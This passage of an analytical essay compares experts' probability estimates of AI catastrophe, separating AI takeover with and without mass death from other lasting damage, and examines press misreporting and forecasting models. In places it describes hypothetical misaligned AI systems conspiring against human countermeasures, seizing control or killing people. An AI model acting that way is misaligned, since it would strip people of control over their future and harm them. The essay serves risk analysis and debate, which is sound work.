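The disagreement is easier to see in the chance of permanent ruin given that AI systems don't take over. David Johnston, who answered the same question as Barnett, estimated this almost directly. He was at least 99% sure that people would keep investing a commonsense amount in controlling AI, gave a 65% chance that this would be enough, and gave a 70% chance that human politics, with AI's help, would then produce an acceptable outcome. These multiply to 45%. The last estimate implies a 30% chance of failure even if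 control holds.

| Forecaster | Working | Ruin, given no takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Critch | 50 / 65 | 77% |
| Christiano (2023) | 24 / 78 | 31% |
| Johnston | 100 − 70 | 30% |
| Ngo | 6.7 / 75.9 | 9%, if unassigned futures are all fine |
| The blogger | 8 / 97.4 | 8% |

The rows don't measure exactly the same thing. Critch's covers only extinction and counts early loss of control as the takeover, while Johnston's covers any outcome that falls short of acceptable. But the estimates differ too much for definitions alone to explain.

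People who give low figures expect societies to correct their mistakes. One commenter in an online discussion, for example, argued that if AI systems don't lie or tamper egregiously and don't have strong property rights, and if no world war breaks out, then humans will still own the capital, politicians will be able to change a system with obviously bad consequences, and people will choose their own culture.

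The commenter's opponent put the chance of something like gradual disempowerment, or extreme concentration of power with a loss of democracy, at about 40%, and the chance of a direct takeover at perhaps 10%. An AI system without legal rights could work through a person willing to lend it a bank account. People can also see a problem and still be unable to act on it. AI companies, for example, say that competition forces them to continue despite the risks. The opponent compared this to climate change, where a scientific consensus has not produced enough action. The commenter replied that if coordination were this hard, it would be difficult to explain why the world is so prosperous, and that the scientific reports on climate are less gloomy than the opponent suggested.

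Better alignment research can't settle this, because both sides are discussing worlds in which AI does what it is told. It would help more to know whether organisations take decisions back from AI systems when the results are bad, or keep them automated because their competitors do. Researchers could check Critch's claim about successionists by asking people with real power, instead of relying on conversations with developers. How governments treat people they don't need for revenue is also informative. Oil-funded states are the nearest existing case, and they range from Norway to harsh dictatorships, so people's loss of economic value doesn't decide the outcome by itself. But even the dictatorships need human soldiers and police, which a fully automated state would not.

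Recoveries from past wars and tyrannies support Ngo's view that the world is robust. They are weaker evidence about AI, because tyrannies have often fallen when soldiers refused to shoot or a ruler died, and automated enforcement could remove both of these chances for recovery. Prosperity would not be conclusive evidence either, because people retire while obedient machines do the work in both Barnett's good future and his bad one. The two look alike until the machines' values have drifted so far that they stop obeying.

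## What the breakdowns show when set side by side

The five separate futures in Christiano's 2023 breakdown, one of which is ruin without a takeover, can serve as columns for most of the other estimates, although people divided the outcomes differently. The table also includes two figures from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum.

| Person | AI takeover with mass death | AI takeover without mass death | Other mass death | Other lasting damage | The rest |
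|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano (2023) | 11% | 11% | 9% | 15% | 54% |
| Ngo | About 12% | About 12% | Part of 6.7% | Part of 6.7% | 69%, including 33% unassigned |
| Critch | 35%† | Not given | 50%† | Not given | 15% |
| Nesov, if superintelligence comes soon | 10 to 29%† | 67 to 86% | Not given | Not given | 5% |
| Greenblatt, if the 40% is his | Part of 40% | Part of 40% | Not given | Not given | 60% |
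| Rethink Priorities forecaster, for 2100 | 1%† | 9% | 2%† | 4%, or 10% with other moral disasters | 84%, or 78% |
| Blogger who rebutted Yudkowsky and Soares | Part of 2.6% | Part of 2.6% | Part of 8% | Part of 8% | 89% |
| Carlsmith (2021), by 2070 | Part of 5% | Part of 5% | Not given | Not given | 95% |
| Buterin | At least 9%† | At most 3% | Not given | Not given | 88% |

"Part of 8%" means that the person gave a single figure for two columns combined. A dagger marks a figure for extinction only, so in those rows a takeover that killed 70% of people would fall in another column. The last column is whatever remains of 100%, so it includes everything the person didn't estimate.

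Only Christiano and the Rethink Priorities forecaster have a separate figure in every column, and the forecaster's figure for deaths covers only extinction. The large numbers in the right-hand column can therefore include bad outcomes. Carlsmith's 95%, for example, includes people using obedient AI to do terrible things, which he deliberately left out of his report but the blogger did estimate. The blogger's estimate of total risk is about twice Carlsmith's 2021 figure (10.6% against 5%), but the blogger's estimate for takeover alone is about half of Carlsmith's (2.6% against 5%).

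Three people's estimates don't fit into the table. Barnett gave "single digits" for a sudden takeover that kills everyone, and no figure for anything else. Johnston's estimates multiply to a 45% chance of an acceptable outcome and don't divide the other 55%. Levin sorted futures by the share of people that superintelligence kills and gave no separate probability for takeover. He put 63% on under 1% killed, but few of those futures can involve a takeover, because he expects a takeover to kill 89% of people on average.

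### How the order of people changes

Six of these people can be ranked on three different questions.

| Question | From highest to lowest |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | Nesov 95%, Greenblatt 40%, Critch 35%, Ngo 24%, Christiano 22%, Buterin 12% |
| Extinction | Critch 85%, Nesov 10 to 29%, Ngo 15 to 20%, Christiano 9 to 20%, Greenblatt 10 to 13%, Buterin at least 9% |
| Any lasting catastrophe | Nesov at least 95%, Critch at least 85%, Christiano 46%, Greenblatt at least 40%, Ngo 31%, Buterin 12% |

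Nesov's probability of takeover is almost three times Critch's, while Critch's probability of extinction is three to nine times Nesov's, so which of them is more pessimistic depends on the outcome. Ngo's probability of takeover is slightly higher than Christiano's, but his probability of lasting catastrophe is much lower because he thinks the world is hard to derail in ways other than takeover.

Greenblatt's place in the bottom row depends on a missing estimate, his probability of ruin if there is no takeover. If it were 31%, the same as Christiano's, his total would be 40 + 0.60 × 31 ≈ 59%, above Christiano's. With Ngo's 9%, his total would be about 45%, just below Christiano's.

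The middle row is the most surprising. Apart from Critch, everyone puts the probability of extinction at around 10 to 30%, and most of the ranges overlap. The same five people range from 12% to 95% on lasting catastrophe, so most of their disagreement is about futures in which people survive. The numbers aren't strictly comparable, since Nesov assumes that superintelligence comes soon, Christiano counts deaths within ten years of powerful AI, and Greenblatt allows extinction to take up to 300 years. But correcting for these differences would have to change the estimates a lot to explain the gap in the bottom row.

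### Vitalik Buterin's 12% and 9%

Buterin gave his estimates in August 2025 on Doom Debates, a podcast that Liron Shapira hosts. A viewer wrote in a comment under Christiano's 2023 post that Buterin put his p(doom) at about 12% and his probability of extinction by 2050 at 9% or more. Other accounts of the interview also give the 12%, but the 9% comes only from the viewer's comment.

If every extinction by 2050 counts as doom, the two figures imply

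P(extinction by 2050 | doom) ≥ 9 / 12 = 75%

The viewer thought this was much too high and compared it with Christiano's estimates. Christiano's 20% for mass death is an upper limit on his extinction estimate, so his figures give at most 20 / 46 ≈ 43%. The viewer guessed that Christiano's number would be below 30%, because some mass-death outcomes would leave survivors. The figure for 2050 could be lower still. If powerful AI arrived in 2045 and caused extinction in 2054, that would fall within Christiano's ten years but after Buterin's deadline.

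The viewer gave 10% to extinction by 2050 and 60% to doom, which implies a 17% chance of extinction by 2050 given doom. The 10% is close to Buterin's 9%. The two people differ over other outcomes that could count as doom, such as a takeover with survivors, a permanent dictatorship or any catastrophe after 2050. The viewer gives these 50 percentage points, and Buterin at most 3. The viewer suspected that Buterin would raise his 12% for doom if he considered these outcomes, and keep his 9% about the same.

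That may be right, but it depends on what Buterin meant by doom. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, notes in its *List of p(doom) values* that his number "specifically means AI takeover", and the table above follows that note. On this reading, he thinks at least three quarters of takeovers would kill everyone by 2050, while Greenblatt's starting figure is a quarter. If he meant something closer to extinction, the 75% would only describe timing, with the other quarter covering extinctions after 2050, and the viewer's objection would mostly disappear.

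### Disagreements that come from definitions

Another exchange under Christiano's post began with a similar mismatch. A commenter, apparently Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI risk on LessWrong, put the probability of an irreversibly damaged future at 80 to 90%. He had believed Christiano's figure was closer to 20% than to 50%, and on seeing the 46% he said they were not as far apart as he had thought.

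If Dai's figure is taken as 85%, the apparent gap between his estimate and Christiano's was 65 points (85 − 20), and the actual gap was 39 (85 − 46). Different definitions accounted for about two fifths of the apparent gap. Dai was probably remembering Christiano's estimate for takeover (22%) or mass death (20%).

Dai also asked what to call the broader risk. He had been using "AI-related x-risk" (short for existential risk), but he noticed that most of the 46% isn't "from AI" in Christiano's sense. Someone suggested "x-risk driven by explosive (technological) growth", then added that the point of no return might come before the explosion. People will tend to remember the 22% rather than the 46% because only the 22% has an agreed name.

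It is harder to notice when two estimates assume different conditions. One reader gave more than 95% to a very bad outcome, and Christiano answered with his 50% for takeover if nobody tries to prevent it. The reader later explained that the 95% was conditional on whatever people do try being insufficient. Even a strict international treaty might be insufficient, for instance, if a small team could secretly build superintelligence on a few chips. This condition nearly assumes the conclusion, because measures that prevent a catastrophe are by definition sufficient. The only futures that meet the condition and still avoid catastrophe are those in which people escape through luck, and the reader thought these very unlikely.

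The reader declined to give a firm probability that society's response would be adequate, so nobody can work out the unconditional figure. If that probability were 40%, and adequate responses always succeeded, the unconditional figure would be 0.60 × 95% = 57%. At 80%, it would be 19%, lower than Christiano's 22%.

Some large gaps shrink less than this. In an online post addressed to Joshua Achiam, a safety researcher at OpenAI, the writer understood him to put the chance that misaligned AGI kills all humans by 2032 at about one in a million. The writer couldn't tell from this what Achiam thought about takeover, because he might not expect AGI by 2032, or he might think that AGI couldn't take over but much smarter systems could. The writer also guessed that Achiam regarded misalignment as bad but not existential, and worried more about things like new superweapons in a war between great powers.

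The event in Achiam's figure is narrow. Suppose that somebody gives 30% to a takeover at some point, thinks a tenth of that risk comes before 2032, and expects a quarter of takeovers to cause extinction. Their probability for the same event would be

30% × 10% × 25% = 0.75%

A person with a fairly high p(doom) could give it less than 1%. But 0.75% is still 7,500 times one in a million, so Achiam must disagree strongly with this imaginary forecaster about at least one of the three inputs. The writer thought a takeover probably wouldn't kill literally everyone but had a high probability of killing billions, and so preferred to ask about "violent misaligned AI takeover", in which many people die or come to harm.

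### How the press reported Christiano in 2023

In April 2023 a writer could truthfully have reported Christiano's estimate of AI risk as 11% (a takeover that kills most people), 15% (takeover by AI that humans build), 20% (mass death), 22% (any takeover) or 46% (any irreversible damage).

Journalists mostly used Christiano's less precise remarks on the Bankless podcast. Fortune printed both the 10 to 20% for a deadly takeover and the 50-50 for doom in general, so its readers could see that he had two numbers. The headline of Business Insider's *Ex-OpenAI researcher says there's a 50% chance AI development could end in 'doom'* (2023) has the larger number, and the article opens with the smaller one. A summary at the top of the article gives "maybe a 10-20% chance of AI takeover" but doesn't mention deaths, so his estimate for deadly takeovers appears as an estimate for all takeovers, which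 he thought were about twice as likely.

Other outlets then chose one number or the other for their headlines. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* relied on Business Insider's report and used the 50% in its headline. Al-Sibai's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, in Futurism, quoted the full range in the text but only the top of it in the headline. A reader of both headlines could easily have concluded that Christiano had changed his mind or that one outlet had misquoted him, although both numbers came from the same interview.

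Christiano's two podcast figures are consistent with his breakdown. The breakdown's 11% falls within the 10 to 20% he gave on the podcast, and its 46% is close to his 50-50. He published the breakdown on 27 April, six days before Fortune and Business Insider reported on the podcast, so the more exact figures were already available.

A similar thing happened in September 2026, but without numbers. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) counts Christiano among the pioneers in its headline. It quotes him on "irreversible loss of control" and the possibility that most people could die. He did not say that everyone would. His statement describes the deaths as a possible result of losing control of superintelligence, but Semafor printed "Most people could die" as a separate warning, without the "if" in front of it.

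### Headline numbers without a breakdown

Many of the best-known estimates are not broken down, so one can only compare which outcome each person named and over what period.

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the company with a warning about its work. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Hubinger said the odds of human extinction within the next decade were over 10%. He gave an outcome, a period and a lower limit, but the estimate doesn't cover takeovers that people survive, other lasting damage, or anything after 2036.

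Hubinger's missing takeover figure could be almost anything above 10%. If extinction happens only through a takeover, and he agrees with Greenblatt's original estimate that a quarter of takeovers cause extinction, then his probability of a takeover within the decade is over 40%. If he thinks 75% of takeovers do, as Buterin's numbers seem to imply, it is over 13%. If he thinks almost all of them do, as Yudkowsky does, it is barely more than 10%.

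Even this clear estimate changed slightly in the press. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* includes Hubinger's wording, but its opening summary refers to a chance that AI could wipe out humanity "this decade", which is about four years rather than ten. The phrase probably came from Coxon, who had written that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, about 4 points of it would fall before the end of 2030, so the summary more than doubles the rate of risk.

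Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". He named no outcome and no date. The phrase could cover extinction, a takeover with survivors, a terrorist attack with an engineered virus or a permanent dictatorship. Christiano's 2023 figures for outcomes that fit the phrase run from 11% for a deadly takeover to 46% for any irreversible damage, so Amodei's estimate could be more than twice Christiano's or about half of it, depending on what he meant.

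Axios compares a 10% p(doom) to Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison fits Hubinger's figure, which is about deaths, better than Amodei's 25%, because nobody knows how many deaths Amodei's figure includes.

Geoffrey Hinton's estimate has a clearer outcome, but it is uncertain whether it assumes no regulation. Axios reports that he has estimated a 10 to 20% chance of AI causing human extinction. PauseAI describes his number as the chance of extinction in the next 30 years "if unregulated". Christiano's estimate for takeover by human-built AI was 15% with realistic prevention efforts and about 50% with none, so a condition like this can more than double an estimate. If Hinton did assume no regulation, his unconditional estimate would presumably be lower.

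In a 2024 question-and-answer session with METR, Hinton also gave more than 50% as his independent impression, meaning what he would believe if he ignored other people's opinions. His 10 to 20% estimate took into account that other experts were less worried. Neither answer includes a figure for a takeover that people survive.

**Daniel Kokotajlo** left OpenAI in 2024 and runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress. His usual headline estimate, 70 to 80% from April 2025, doesn't specify an outcome. When the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours interviewed him, the host introduced *AI 2027*, of which he is the lead author, as a forecast of "AI takeover by 2030". The narrator of a video included in the interview described the same scenario as a prediction of human extinction unless people make different choices.

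The scenario contains both, since its AI systems kill people after they have practically won, but this doesn't show how to divide the 70 to 80%. The authors chose the most plausible continuation at each step of the ending in which companies race ahead, but a story written this way can still be improbable as a whole. If it had ten steps and each continuation had a 60% chance, the entire story would have a 0.6% chance. A forecaster might therefore end the most plausible story with extinction and still expect survivors in a good share of takeovers.

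Kokotajlo's remarks in the interview suggest that his number might cover more than misaligned AI. He imagines a few companies running millions of copies of their best systems, so that about ten minds decide almost everything. Nobody can currently choose what those minds value, because nobody has solved alignment. If somebody solved it, a handful of people might get to choose, and that could lead to a permanent human dictatorship, which belongs in the column for other lasting damage.

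### Lists with a single column

PauseAI's page lists these estimates together, and a volunteer-edited online encyclopedia has a longer list covering 39 people. PauseAI warns that people use different definitions and often don't specify a time horizon, and the encyclopedia has footnotes for about a third of its entries. But most readers look at the percentages, not the footnotes that show why the numbers aren't comparable.

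| Person | Number in the encyclopedia's column | What the number refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | 50% | Any irreversible damage to humanity's future within ten years of powerful AI |
| Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Safety Institute | 50% | An unspecified doom, if someone creates artificial superintelligence |
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | Extinction within a decade from 2026 |
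| Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning | 20% | A catastrophe in which AI, or people using it, turn against humanity |
| Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist | 5 to 50% | Any way that humans doom themselves with AI as one of the causes, depending on the definition |
| Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of Open Philanthropy | 10 to 90% | Takeover probabilities that he wouldn't dismiss as overconfident |

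In this column, Christiano's estimate is about five times Hubinger's. But Hubinger gave a number only for extinction, and Christiano's 2023 figures are consistent with an extinction risk of 9 to 20%, so the two might agree on that outcome. Christiano's and Irving's estimates look identical, but Irving's 50% assumes that superintelligence exists. If Irving thought superintelligence had a 60% chance of ever being built, his unconditional figure would be 30%.

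Karnofsky's entry comes from his discussion of a scenario in which transformative AI arrives very soon. He wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of takeover in that scenario below 10% or above 90%. This range isn't his own estimate, so a reader who took the midpoint would wrongly credit him with 50%.

Even the footnotes can mislead. Christiano's footnote describes the 50% correctly but gives about 20% for human extinction, when his 20% was for most humans dying. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, is listed at 5 to 50% with a date of May 2025, but the estimate comes from a written interview in May 2011. The 2025 date is when an editor looked up the page, so a reader could mistake a 14-year-old opinion for a recent one.

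The choice of list also affects how worried a person looks. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*, from March 2023, the blogger Scott Alexander listed Christiano at 10 to 20%, while the encyclopedia lists him at 50%. Alexander listed the philosopher Will MacAskill at 3%, and the encyclopedia has 1 to 10%. MacAskill has elsewhere described the existential risk from AI takeover as high but not extremely high, "e.g. 1%-40%". Aaronson is at 2% in Alexander's list and 5 to 50% in the encyclopedia. Part of that increase may be a real change of mind over three and a half years of AI progress, but the two entries use different definitions, so we can't tell how much.

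Using two columns, one for extinction and one for any lasting catastrophe, would fix some of this. Christiano would have 9 to 20% in the first and 46% in the second, and Hubinger would have over 10% in the first and a blank in the second. Amodei's 25% might go in the second column, with a question mark. Kokotajlo's 70 to 80% would probably go there too, leaving his first column empty.

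## Objections to breakdowns, and whether the split should change decisions

Splitting a list of risk estimates into two columns by outcome helps only if the numbers are meaningful, and some of the people who provide them doubt that they are.

### Guesses divided into smaller guesses

Geoffrey Hinton, whose 10 to 20% estimate is one of the most quoted, told CNN that anybody who gives such a probability "is really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Ngo usually doesn't try to produce explicit probabilities, because he doesn't find them very useful.

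In September 2026 the political commentator Richard Hanania drew a harsher conclusion from two sets of expert estimates. He wrote that outsiders can usually trust an expert consensus, but here "the field can't agree on anything". In the first set, from 2022, estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.1% to 100%. They were spread about evenly on a logarithmic scale, so roughly as many fell between 0.1% and 1% as between 10% and 100%. The second set, from December 2024, covered extinction or extreme disempowerment, and the middle half of the estimates lay between 1% and 25%.

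If experts can't agree on a total, dividing it into parts might seem to make things worse. The arithmetic is kinder than that. Suppose that each of the three parts of Christiano's 46% (22, 9 and 15) could easily be wrong by half its value. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical error in the total is

√(11² + 4.5² + 7.5²) ≈ 14 points

or about 30% of the total. If the same pessimistic mood pushes all three parts up together, the error is 23 points, which is still only half of the total. So the parts are shakier than their sum, but the sum is no worse for having been divided.

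Objections to the number of digits are fairer. Christiano's "0.5 significant figures", taken literally, could mean rounding every estimate to the nearest of 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100%. Takeover and the 46% total would then both become 30%, and the other two parts would become 10% each, so the parts would no longer add up to the total. He needs the extra digits to keep the sums consistent, but they don't mean the estimates are that accurate.

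Christiano defends his numbers as a way to communicate what he believes, without claiming to have a calibrated model. A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and nobody can check this for an event that happens at most once. But an uncalibrated breakdown can still be clear enough to argue with. Ngo thought the numbers conveyed little, yet he could say where he and Christiano really differed (lasting catastrophe without a takeover), partly because both had given that outcome a separate figure.

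A breakdown could also explain some of the spread that bothered Hanania. The 2024 estimates combined extinction with disempowerment, and the forecasters compared earlier differ far more about futures with survivors than about extinction. But the 2022 estimates were for extinction alone and still spanned three orders of magnitude, so better definitions won't eliminate the disagreement.

One of Hanania's readers suggested that some optimists probably give low estimates because they expect governments to ban or restrict the technology. If so, it would be a mistake to cite those estimates as a reason not to regulate. Separating the outcomes doesn't reveal this expectation, so forecasters also have to state what they assume about policy, as Christiano did when he gave separate figures for takeover with and without efforts at prevention.

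Another reader asked Christiano how much he would expect his numbers to change if he were an expert forecaster who had reviewed all the public information and thought very hard. The answer would show how much of the uncertainty comes from his own imprecision and how much from things nobody knows. His numbers for the parts he had only considered in passing might change a lot, which a percentage alone doesn't show.

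### Categories with unclear edges

One reader of Christiano's post thought its questions were "all still ambiguous, just a little bit less ambiguous". Christiano clarified that "most humans" meant more than half. That settles which futures count as mass death, but not whether extinction includes a future where AI systems leave so few people alive that the species ends when they die of old age.

His phrase "irreversibly messed up our future" is harder to apply. A comment under *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* describes a dictatorship in which AI keeps one immortal person in absolute power. Whether this is irreversible depends on the psychology of that person, who might give up power after a thousand years. The commenter imagines a 10% chance of a permanent utopia and a 90% chance of a thousand years under the dictator, after which the same odds apply again. The expected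 number of thousand-year reigns is

0.9 / 0.1 = 9

so utopia arrives after 9,000 years on average, and the chance that it hasn't arrived after 50,000 years is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The long-run future is almost certainly wonderful, and the next few hundred generations would be miserable.

This future is neither good nor irreversibly ruined. It would hardly count as an existential catastrophe under Carlsmith's loose definition, because 9,000 years is a tiny part of the time civilization might have left, but most people who worry about AI-enabled tyranny would want to count it. It could fit in the remaining 54% of Christiano's breakdown, but two people who agreed on every detail of the scenario could still put it in different rows.

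The commenter thinks that rule by a small group is much more likely than rule by one person, and less likely to turn so bizarre. If so, this case might shift Christiano's 15% by only a point or two. A more basic objection concerns the idea of losing control. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that nobody meaningfully chose the transition to the modern world, and that no generation really gets to choose the future as long as strong competition or random drift continues. It is then unclear what humanity would be losing. The writer suggested a clearer version of the worry, which is that even the most powerful individual humans might have unusually little influence over their own lives and the world around them. A forecaster could estimate the probability of that without deciding who controls the future today.

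Outcomes within each category also vary a lot. Another of Christiano's readers asked how he would divide his probability among the bad futures without deaths, given the enormous difference between the world of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and one built to torture people as efficiently as possible. He didn't give a breakdown. Greenblatt mentions in Redwood Research's notes that some outcomes for people now alive could be as bad as death or worse, so a future with fewer deaths isn't always better.

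### Why Greenblatt and Christiano think the split changes little

Greenblatt argues at the start of the same notes that a moderate disagreement about deaths shouldn't change what most people do. He thinks it makes little difference whether someone expects a takeover to kill 25% of people or 90%, or whether they put the chance of extinction given takeover at 10% or 90%, because either way humans lose power and the future is probably much worse than it could have been. Christiano told a reader that it matters whether the chance that everyone literally dies is 10%, 50% or 90%. But he said it matters little to his own priorities, because a world run by AI systems that barely care about humans already looks pretty bad.

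Their argument depends on how much value a takeover with survivors would destroy. Suppose that extinction destroys all of the future's value and that a takeover with survivors destroys 95% of it. The expected loss from a takeover is then

0.10 × 100% + 0.90 × 95% = 95.5%

if extinction has a 10% probability, and 99.5% if it has a 90% probability. The gap of four points would hardly affect anybody's choice of career. But if a future with survivors keeps half of its value, perhaps because the AI systems themselves lead worthwhile lives, the same calculation gives 55% and 95%. Preventing a takeover is then almost twice as important to a person who expects extinction as to one who doesn't.

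One reader of the notes said they never knew how seriously to take percentages like these. Another replied that they ask whether believing the result would change their strategy, and that here it wouldn't, because even assumptions that seemed very optimistic left an unacceptable risk. One of Hanania's readers likewise thought that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar policies, since in both cases people should try to make the risk hundreds of times smaller.

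Ignoring the split is reasonable if the only decision is whether to take the risk seriously, but the split matters more for the many decisions about which risk to reduce. *Varieties of Doom* objects to a related habit, treating any p(doom) above 10% as settling what a person should do about AI.

### Takeover or other lasting damage

A reader commenting on Christiano's post pointed out that he considered failures such as "driving ourselves crazy" about as likely as a takeover. Hardly anybody works on these failures, so the reader thought they might be a great opportunity if anyone could find a workable strategy. Another reader replied that they are probably much harder to influence because they would happen later. By then people would already have huge amounts of superhuman AI labour, and anything researchers do now might add little to that.

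With Christiano's figures, cutting the takeover risk by 1% of its value removes 0.22 percentage points. To do as much good, work on other lasting damage would have to cut its 15% risk by about 1.5% of its value. With Ngo's figures, it would have to cut his entire 6.7% for misuse by about 3.6% of its value. Switching from one breakdown to the other therefore changes the comparison by a factor of about two and a half. How neglected and tractable each problem is could easily matter more. The second reader's point about timing is also serious, though it applies less to harmful commitments that governments might make early, before they have much AI labour to advise them.

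The split matters most for measures that reduce one risk and increase the other. MacAskill, who favours many modest measures against takeover, adds that they ideally shouldn't make other dangers worse, such as human coups or the concentration of power. For example, a government might merge the leading AI companies into a single project. This would end the race between them, which could make a takeover less likely, but it would also give a few officials a tool for seizing power. Suppose that it cuts takeover risk by a fifth and raises the risk of other lasting damage by 30%:

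| | Change in takeover risk | Change in other lasting damage | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano (22% and 15%) | −4.4 points | +4.5 points | No improvement |
| Ngo (24.1% and 6.7%) | −4.8 points | +2.0 points | 2.8 points safer |

The merger's effects are invented, and Ngo's 6.7% covers misuse generally. But two people with nearly the same probability of takeover could reasonably disagree about the merger, and readers couldn't tell why from their headline numbers.

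### People alive now and people in the long run

Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, explains why the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman gave up research to found the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. If mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. This multiplies 0.1% by the world's population, which is correct because Gowers uses "x-risk" to mean extinction only.

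The same reduction in the probability of takeover would save fewer people, and how many depends on the split. The reduction would save about 7 million people if a takeover kills 90% of people on average, about 4 million with Greenblatt's estimate of 50%, and about 2 million with 25%. This difference, which Greenblatt and Christiano mostly set aside, should therefore matter to someone who cares mainly about people now alive and is choosing between AI safety and, say, malaria.

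The split also affects which safety work looks worthwhile. Greenblatt notes that some measures could reduce deaths from failed takeover attempts without preventing a takeover in the long run. Stockpiling masks and vaccines against an engineered pandemic might be one such measure. It could save hundreds of millions of people alive today, but if AI systems took over anyway, someone who counts only the long-run future would see little benefit beyond delaying the takeover.

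One reader of the notes divided doom into two kinds. In the first, everyone dies suddenly and early within the next century. In the second, far fewer people are born and thrive over the following 500 or more years than otherwise would have. The first implies the second but not the reverse, and the reader gave the second a high probability and the first a much lower one.

### Telling the public what to fear

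According to *Varieties of Doom*, people switch between different outcomes when they discuss doom, some milder than death and some worse, and so appear to agree more than they do. A campaigner who warns that everyone will die but expects most people to survive a takeover may win supporters, then lose them once they learn what the campaigner expects. A reader of Greenblatt's notes thought the death toll mattered little for most decisions, but that it did matter for judging whether the thesis of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is wrong.

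In an online post addressed to Joshua Achiam, the writer, very probably Greenblatt, preferred to ask about "violent misaligned AI takeover." "Misaligned" here refers to AI systems that conspire against people and their countermeasures, not ones that users can trick into misbehaving. The question assumes that AI able to replace top human experts in most non-physical work exists by 2032, but takeovers by later, more powerful systems also count. People with different timelines can therefore answer the same question.

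The phrase is probably clearer to the public than "existential catastrophe", but it leaves out takeovers in which nobody comes to harm. Greenblatt thinks these would probably make the future much worse too. In Christiano's breakdown, they might account for up to half of the takeover risk.

Surviving may not reassure people either. One reader of Greenblatt's notes would bet that a significant share of the population finds the alternatives to death more frightening than death. For instance, religious people who expect their souls to live on might rather die than have AI systems upload them and trade them to aliens for a zoo. Forecasters who publish a breakdown would have to specify what kind of survival they mean.

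### Katja Grace's guide to guessing

Katja Grace, who founded the research project AI Impacts, gave a talk in 2023 to help people make their own estimates before combining them with other people's. She worried that if most people defer to others, a community can end up repeating a few early guesses. She also thought that understanding exactly why something is a problem makes it easier to see what to do about it.

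Grace separates the question of whether AI will kill everyone from the question of whether humans or AI systems will shape the long-term future, and she mostly discusses the second. Her method is to estimate how much of the world's thinking will work toward bad futures. She expects AI to supply so much new thinking that the human contribution becomes small, so she divides up the AI part:

| Step | Her guess |
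|---|---|
| AI thinking done by agents, meaning systems that pursue goals | 28% |
| Share of their own thinking that agents can use for their own goals | 50% |
| Share of the other AI thinking that agents manage to control | 20% |
| Share of agents' goals that are bad | 50% |

She said she had made the numbers up. They give

(0.28 × 50% + 0.72 × 20%) × 50% ≈ 14%

as the share of thinking that serves bad goals. This isn't a probability of catastrophe. An average of 14% could mean that bad goals get 14% in every possible future and never dominate, or that they get everything in 14% of futures and nothing in the rest. Grace therefore built a second model with a range of values for each step, including the share of thinking that goes toward good futures. In 27% of the resulting futures, more thinking served bad goals than good ones.

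She lowered this to about 18% because AI systems with different bad goals might get in each other's way, and because thinking isn't the only resource that matters. Smart systems also won't necessarily accumulate power if people own them and keep the money the systems earn. Her overall probability of doom that morning was 19%, though she warned that she might change it the next day.

The guide is useful because a listener who disagrees can change one row and see how the result changes. But it covers only one scenario, in which bad AI agents take control, and Grace told the audience to consider others before settling on a total. It has no step for deaths, so its result is comparable to Christiano's 22% but not to his 11% or 15%. Grace also conceded that multiplying so many guesses may be a fallacy, though she guessed that it was fine here.

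### The 2026 tree of threat pathways

A team at AI Safety Camp, a programme in which volunteers work on safety research, published an interactive website in 2026 that does the multiplication for its users. Herrington, in *We made a map of the doom debate*, explains that the team wanted a structure people could share whatever their views, so every part of it had to be a mathematical statement. The user picks a danger E and a period, such as extinction within 30 years, and divides possible worlds into a set A and everything else. The probability of the danger is then

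P(E) = P(A) × P(E | A) + P(not A) × P(E | not A)

The tree applies this rule four times. It first separates worlds in which AI makes the danger more likely from those in which it doesn't. It then divides the first group by whether most of the danger comes from one dominant system or from several. It divides the single-system worlds by whether that system can represent what would cause the catastrophe, and divides those in which it can by whether the system expects its own actions to cause one.

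For each number, the site calculates how much the total changes when the user changes that number slightly. For a conditional probability, this sensitivity equals the probability of being in that kind of world, so it is easy to work out by hand. In one of Herrington's examples, raising the risk in worlds with several AI systems from 10% to 15% raises the total by 2.2 points, so the person in the example must put about 44% on those worlds (2.2 / 5).

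Users can also compare two people's trees to find the disagreements that matter most. Settling a disagreement about one number can widen the gap between their totals if the person who is more pessimistic overall was the more optimistic one on that number and adopts the other's estimate.

The site partly answers the complaint about false precision by letting users enter ranges. Someone who says 60% today but might say 50% or 70% tomorrow can see how much that range widens the final answer. Building the tree also led the team to think that powerful and otherwise aligned AI was much more likely to cause disasters by mistake, a risk they had paid little attention to before. They compare anyone who dismisses the idea to a chimpanzee who thinks that humans are too clever to cause climate change because they can reach the moon.

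The tree's main limitation for breaking down risk by outcome is that it handles only one danger at a time. A user can estimate the probability that "everyone dies", then change the label to "existential catastrophe" and start again, but the tree doesn't represent the overlap between the two. Nothing in the published description would stop a careless user from giving extinction a higher probability than existential catastrophe, which includes it.

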